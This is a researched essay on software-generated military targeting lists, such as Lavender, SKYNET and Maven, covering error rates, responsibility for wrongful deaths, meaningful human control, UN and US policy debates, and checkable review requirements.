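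To properly compare how often informants and a program lead to the wrong person, an armed force would have to record how each target first came to its attention, what other evidence it had, and whether it would have attacked without the program. Outsiders would then have to investigate a random sample of strikes to find out who died. If informants led to the wrong person 15 percent of the time and a program 10 percent, investigators would need about 680 strikes of each type to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The United States carried out only about 400 drone strikes in Pakistan. Detecting a difference between 30 and 10 percent would take about 60 of each.

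An agency could also test the program without any strikes. It could take the records of several hundred people whose roles it later established, remove what it learned afterwards, and see how well the program and a team of analysts each classified them. Lives saved are harder to count, but the agency could at least record what each confirmed courier led to.

### Who answers for a wrong death?

Suppose a missile kills the driver. The modeller trained the program on doubtful examples, but described its results as leads. The analyst had fifty files to read that day and took the driver's high score as a sign that someone had already investigated him. The commander saw a summary with a name and two sources of intelligence. The pilot saw a truck and followed an order. Each of them can honestly say that somebody else decided the driver was a courier, but nobody weighed all the evidence.

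The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", because nobody may deserve the blame when one kills the wrong person. Here people made every decision, so the difficulty is dividing the blame among them. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and argue that developers, procurement officers and operators, as well as military commanders, can be criminally liable for what the systems do. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, also assigns responsibility to political leaders, engineers, contractors, and individuals who choose to take part or resist.

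*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) puts more weight on institutions, drawing on the political scientist Neta Crawford. She argues that some civilian deaths are a foreseeable result of an army's rules, procedures and training, and that blaming individual soldiers overlooks how the institution shaped their choices. Software settings can have the same effect as rules of engagement.

Whoever lowers a cut-off such as Lavender's to get more names also decides roughly how many innocent people will be on the list, though not which ones. That person should bear most of the responsibility for the predictable mistakes, even if every analyst was careful. An analyst should answer for what she could have checked in the time she had, and for approving names she knew she hadn't checked. A modeller should be responsible for reporting the test results honestly and for warning commanders who use a list of leads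 as a list of targets. A pilot usually can't judge who the target is, but should answer for what he can see, such as a child walking up to the target's truck.

Dividing the blame this way requires a record of who knew what, and bereaved families rarely get one. Faisal bin Ali Jaber, whose relatives died in the 2012 strike on Khashamir, travelled to Washington to ask why. Cori Crider, the lawyer who went with him, writes in The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* that White House officials met him but nobody gave him an explanation. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the Pentagon had also issued no official statement four and a half months after American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people. Phone metadata is not known to have been used in that bombing.

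Crider concludes that two of bin Ali Jaber's relatives died because of a "semi-automated targeting matrix". She infers this from the shortage of American informants in Yemen and from strikes on unidentified people, not from any document about the case. By other accounts, the two men were meeting three suspected militants when the missiles hit. The crew may have been aiming at those three, in which case the fault might lie with whoever decided it was acceptable to kill the two unknown men beside them.

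## Does meaningful human control cover the choice of candidates?

In every strike described so far, a person approved the target, at least formally. Campaigners and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about when such approval amounts to "meaningful human control", mostly with reference to weapons that can attack by themselves. They have not settled whether the standard also applies to a program that only suggests whom to attack. The answer determines whether new rules on autonomous weapons would affect a system like Lavender.

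### Where the standard came from

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that meant. A person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them to is in the loop but has very little control.

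In briefings for the UN talks that followed, Article 36 proposed three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need enough information, including why an object has been suggested as a target. Someone has to deliberately start the attack, and someone has to answer for the result. The first requirement already covers part of target generation, because an officer who knows only that 417 scored highly doesn't know why the program suggested it.

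The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines:

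- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its results can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every result, and having someone approve every result doesn't guarantee that either is met.

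### Testing a phone score

We can test tracking by changing a morally relevant fact and seeing whether the outcome changes. Suppose the driver whose number ends in 417 carries cloth in one case, and in another makes the same trips and calls but carries orders for an ambush. His phone records are identical in both cases, so his score is too. The score alone therefore fails the tracking condition as a basis for killing him.

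An analyst can fix this, but only by finding evidence that differs between the two cases. The system as a whole responds to what he is doing if she calls the firm whose goods he carries, but not if she reads another month of his phone records or listens only to check that he is a man. Whether the "human in the loop" on the NSA's slide satisfied the condition depends on what evidence that person checked.

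The score does much better if the agency uses it only to decide whether 417 deserves an hour of an analyst's time.

The tracing condition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because it requires at least one person to understand the whole system, and the modeller, the analyst and the commander may each understand only one part. An agency could appoint an officer to set the cut-off, learn the program's precision at that setting and sign for its use.

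Meeting both conditions wouldn't make a strike right. The tracking condition refers to "relevant" moral reasons, and governments disagree about which reasons are relevant. A long-serving al-Qaeda courier is probably a lawful target under the American account of membership, but may not be under the Red Cross's. An officer who knows and accepts that one name in ten is wrong also satisfies the tracing condition. He is in control of the system, and the objection is to how he uses it.

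### Weapons that select and engage

Governments have mostly drawn the boundary much later in the process. The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ..." (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). A semi-autonomous system can engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped "human" from "human operator" in the first definition, but the revised directive also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

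The word "select" matters more. The Future of Life Institute quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who asked whether it means "detect" or "select". If it means detecting, a program that picks 417 out of 55 million phones does half of what makes a weapon autonomous. But the directive's 2012 glossary describes target selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged". By that definition, SKYNET selected nobody, and an officer who approved a strike would have done the selecting.

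The ICRC uses the word more broadly, to include searching for, detecting and identifying a target. But its definition of an autonomous weapon also requires the weapon to attack. A draft that government experts discussed at the UN in 2025 similarly covered systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. A program that only produces names doesn't engage anyone, so it falls outside all three definitions.

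This can leave a gap even when a weapon is highly autonomous. Suppose a program proposes 500 phones, an officer approves the whole list in an afternoon, and a drone then finds and attacks each phone by itself. The drone would arguably count as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected its targets. The directive would apply to the drone, but not to the program that largely determined whom it attacked.

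There are still good reasons to keep the scope narrow. When a weapon picks its own target, nobody considers that particular attack before it happens, a problem that a list does not raise. David Deptula, a retired American general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters most is whether AI is "supporting the kill chain" or "controlling the kill chain", meaning the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. During the war with Iran, the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*.

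A wider scope is also hard to define. A search engine, a translation tool and a spreadsheet of phone numbers can all influence whom an army attacks, and a treaty that covered them would cover most intelligence work. Even the existing categories are hard to apply. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many current weapons fit more than one of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode.

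Armed forces also want AI to help select targets. Joseph Votel, another retired general, supports this because AI can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that acknowledges a serious case for military AI while calling for attention to its risks, describes the advantage as observing and deciding before the enemy does. A rule that slowed this process could lead to soldiers' deaths.

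The software to be covered is hard to define, but a rule could apply only to software that nominates or ranks people or objects for attack, which would include Lavender and exclude a spreadsheet. The first argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the final decision involves some judgment. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds and checks only for a male voice, as one reportedly did in Gaza, has hardly considered the attack.

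### Choices made before the review

People who want a broader standard argue that whoever designs the search decides much of the outcome in advance. The labels determine what kind of person the program looks for, the features determine which habits count against people, and the cut-off determines how many names reach an analyst, who then chooses only among those names.

A late review can correct some early mistakes. If the program flagged 417 because a courier once owned the handset, an analyst with access to other evidence may find out. But if the agency counts everyone who works for a militant group's ministry as a militant, an analyst who carefully checks a clerk there will confirm that he works for the ministry and approve him as a target. To spare him, she would have to reject the agency's definition, and her job is normally to apply it.

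The cut-off also affects how long analysts can spend on each name. If ten analysts working 40 hours a week have one week to review the list, they can spend an hour on each of 400 names. They would have six minutes for each of 4,000 names, and 39 seconds for each of Lavender's 37,000. So an officer who lowers the cut-off without adding staff makes the list worse and leaves analysts less time to check each name.

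Later approval could make up for judgment lost earlier if a team ignored the score and investigated each person from scratch. This could turn even a very bad list into a sound one, although it would take a lot of time. The better argument against relying on later approval is that agencies use such software to avoid that work, so they are unlikely to do it afterwards.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, reached a related conclusion by studying ordinary air operations. Before a planned strike, different people develop the target, choose the weapon, estimate the damage and check the law. The pilot may release a guided bomb through cloud at coordinates that others supplied, without seeing the target. She argues that control is spread across the whole targeting process, and that a debate about only the last person to act, or only the weapon, leaves out most of that control.

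Her account supports extending meaningful human control to target generation, since it is part of the process. It also counts against requiring a single person to control everything, because air forces did not work that way before machine learning either. Her account is in some tension with the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand the system. The two can be compatible if that person knows how the parts work and who is responsible for each, without having to do every job.

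Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It deals with decision-support software separately, under existing law. This division is sensible, because a ban on a type of weapon would be a poor way to regulate how an analyst reads a file. But it leaves target-generating software without the specific prohibitions that the ICRC wants for weapons. The advocacy group Article 36 goes further and calls for a halt to AI-generated targets.

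### Policy choices and the school in Minab

Others worry that both sides give the software too much attention. Some commentators reacted to Lavender by imagining machines escaping human control, and +972 Magazine asked experts about that reaction. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, replied that the technology was a problem, but so was the way the army used it, "and those are human decisions." The technology reporter Brian Merchant said, "The problem isn't with the AI." He thought AI gave armies a rationale for being more violent or careless, which they might already have wanted to be.

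Much of the evidence from Gaza supports this view of who is to blame. According to the officers, people lowered the cut-off, approved the 20-second checks and decided how many civilians could die for each junior suspect, a limit that a better classifier would not have changed.

But the same experts describe software that changed what people did. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, said that relying on it too heavily lent the destruction a "veneer of rationality". Alonso Gurmendi Dunkelberg, who teaches international relations, was struck by how much autonomy the army had given it. If officers approve a computer's list more readily than a colleague's, the decision to use a computer matters, even though people made that decision too.

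The dispute over Minab shows how easily people can blame the wrong machine for a strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, US forces bombed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, a Guardian essay, puts the death toll at between 175 and 180, most of them girls aged seven to 12. Within days, people were asking whether Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, had selected the school as a target.

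Baker argues that it had not. He cites CNN's reporting that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military facility. It had once belonged to a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but satellite images show that it had become a school by 2016. The Americans ran their targeting on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and its object-detection software. Claude was part of a later addition that let analysts search and summarise intelligence reports.

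Baker writes that "people failed to update a database" and that others built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal. In tests of Maven, the stated goal by 2024 was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 soldiers 72 seconds per decision.

His explanation of the database is persuasive, but he is less able to rule out any role for Claude, because he relied on public demonstrations and training material and acknowledges that a civilian can know only so much about Maven. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Both accounts could be true, since a program that summarises reports can help to plan many attacks without detecting any targets. What its summaries leave out can also affect where analysts look.

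Minab is an awkward case for all three positions. Defenders of a narrow scope can point out that no autonomous weapon was involved, but keeping people in charge did not prevent the strike on the school. Those who favour a broad scope can say that the fatal mistake came early in the process, but it was an old database entry that no classifier is known to have caused. Critics who emphasise human choices are right that people neglected the entry, but they also have to explain why nobody noticed in time, and the speed of the software may be part of the reason.

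### Geneva and Washington

Governments have tried to write international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed text. Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a weaker plan to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 both had been removed.

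The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and have not decided its content or legal status. Løvold supports a treaty, but the headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

Even if the Geneva talks had fully succeeded, the resulting agreement would probably not have covered Lavender, because the talks concerned weapons that also engage their targets. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, nevertheless included "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies she said were already on the battlefield. The failure of the talks supports one argument for a narrow scope, which is that if states can't agree to negotiate about weapons that attack without approval, adding intelligence software would make agreement even less likely.

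A separate UN process does include such software. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, and the next year the secretary-general collected the views of governments and organisations. The ICRC submitted its advice on decision-support systems. The Assembly then called for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These exchanges are a better place to discuss target generation, but they have no mandate to negotiate binding rules.

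In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* directs the Pentagon to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. Just Security wanted the update to clarify how the directive's definitions apply to AI used earlier in the kill chain, since rules about "the weapon system" may not cover a network in which most of the autonomy lies outside the weapon itself.

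The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2016 American diplomats explained that this phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It doesn't specify how long an analyst should spend on the driver's file. Officials have sometimes overstated this requirement. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth.

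Two proposals in Congress would go a little further. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning comes before any weapon fires, so this could cover target generation, but NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. In the House, Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios describes its main aim as keeping the final decision to use lethal force with people, which is the narrow view. But the bill would also require a non-AI check on targets, which would apply earlier.

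On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice expressly included decision-support systems and warned of an "erosion of meaningful human control". The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, and included Joe Chapa, who studies the ethics of military AI. According to Oliverio, critics said their concern was not limited to weapons that select and engage targets. The hearing put this broader view on the congressional record but did not change any rule.

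The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 stayed mostly within the narrow view. Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on the military's use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither limit would prevent an analyst from using a language model to look for suspects in foreign phone records, as long as a person approved any attack. Target generation abroad was not clearly part of the dispute.

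### Requirements that someone could check

Much of this argument is about whether target-finding software belongs in the same category as a weapon. An armed force could avoid that question by setting requirements for the decision to attack a person, whatever software was used beforehand. The table covers five such requirements that an inspector could check. Few of the people involved have commented on all five, so it gives the answers that each side's arguments imply.

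| Requirement | Narrow scope | Broad scope | Emphasis on human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the underlying evidence | Yes, with exceptions for secret sources | Yes, including the program's labels and features | Yes |
| Enough time for each case | Yes for planned attacks, no for troops under fire | Yes, with a limit on the length of the list | Yes, if commanders have to obey it |
| Known error rates | Yes for testing, no for a fixed maximum | Yes, at the cut-off in use | Yes, if a good figure doesn't excuse a bad policy |
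| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, but not enough by itself | Yes |
| Records for later audit | Yes, inside the military | Yes, with outside auditors | Yes, including who set the policy |

An inspector could take a random sample of approved targets and ask what the reviewer saw that the program had not used. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because American analysts had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav government office. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not include the change. Baker cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who found that each review of the target had relied on the one before, so several approvals repeated a single mistake. Requiring reviewers to have a separate source would address this, but an inspector would have to trace both sources to their origins.

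Reviewers also have to be able to understand the evidence. In the fictional attack described by Airwars, the analyst can see a suspect's original message but can't understand it, because the analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. Defenders of a narrow scope should find this requirement easy to accept, since they rely on a person to make the final decision, but they would probably resist showing every reviewer the secret sources behind a file.

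Computer logs can show how long a reviewer had a file open, but not whether she was thinking about it. A fixed minimum review time would endanger soldiers under attack, so advocates of faster decisions would object to it, but they have less reason to object when an army plans to bomb a man at home. In such cases, the rule could limit the number of names to what the staff can properly check. If a proper check takes an hour and the team has 400 hours a week, the program would be allowed to send it no more than 400 names a week. Commanders would then have to raise the cut-off score or hire more analysts.

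A slower pace may prevent mistakes. Baker describes a 2005 study in which John Fyfe, an American air force officer, examined urgent strikes during the invasion of Iraq. Shifts led by British officers, who reconsidered the risks more methodically, had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant harm to bystanders. The British also had stricter rules of engagement, so the extra deliberation may not explain all of the difference.

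**Error rates.** One test before deployment isn't enough, just as one legal review of the software isn't. The Senate's defence bill would write some existing testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and similar tests could apply to target-finding software. Investigators can check a list's precision with a few hundred names or fewer. If they confirmed 29 randomly chosen names without finding a mistake, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one name in ten was wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in a hundred was wrong would take 299 names without a mistake. It is harder to find out the truth about each person from evidence that the program didn't use.

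Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to value reliability in its weapons, so people who share his view should welcome the tests. A legal maximum would be more controversial. Commanders would argue that the acceptable rate depends on what they will do with the list, and they would be right about a list of leads. Supporters of a broad scope could reply that, for a list of people to attack, the military should at least state its maximum before it sees the results.

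A reviewer has little control if others ignore her objections. On the night of the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts about the target. Someone asked him about harm to bystanders, he couldn't explain his concern in those terms, and the attack went ahead. A better rule would let a reviewer stop a case whenever the evidence doesn't identify the target, and require anyone who overrules her to give a signed, written reason.

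An inspector could count refusals and overrulings. A very low refusal rate wouldn't prove that reviewers were approving names without checking them, because the list might be good. But if they approved files the inspector had secretly added and knew to be wrong, they were probably not checking much. All three sides could accept this test, although critics of the policy in Gaza would want reviewers to be able to refuse the permitted number of civilian deaths as well as the target's identity.

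A useful log would include the version of the program, the cut-off, the target's score, the evidence opened, the time spent reviewing it, and the names of those who approved the attack and set the rules. Without such a log, even the military may be unable to reconstruct what happened. American officials have acknowledged using AI in a series of airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and Newswav identifies Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in them. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in Iraq that year, said it could not determine whether it had used AI.

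These records would help a commander show that his staff had checked a target and help critics find out who lowered a cut-off, so both have a reason to want them. They would disagree about who may read them. Armed forces will want to keep them secret, because people could use a list of suspicious features to avoid suspicion. A security-cleared inspector from outside the chain of command could read the records without publishing them. The bereaved would still have to trust the inspector's conclusions, but the inspector would know whether anyone had called the driver's employer before the missile was fired.
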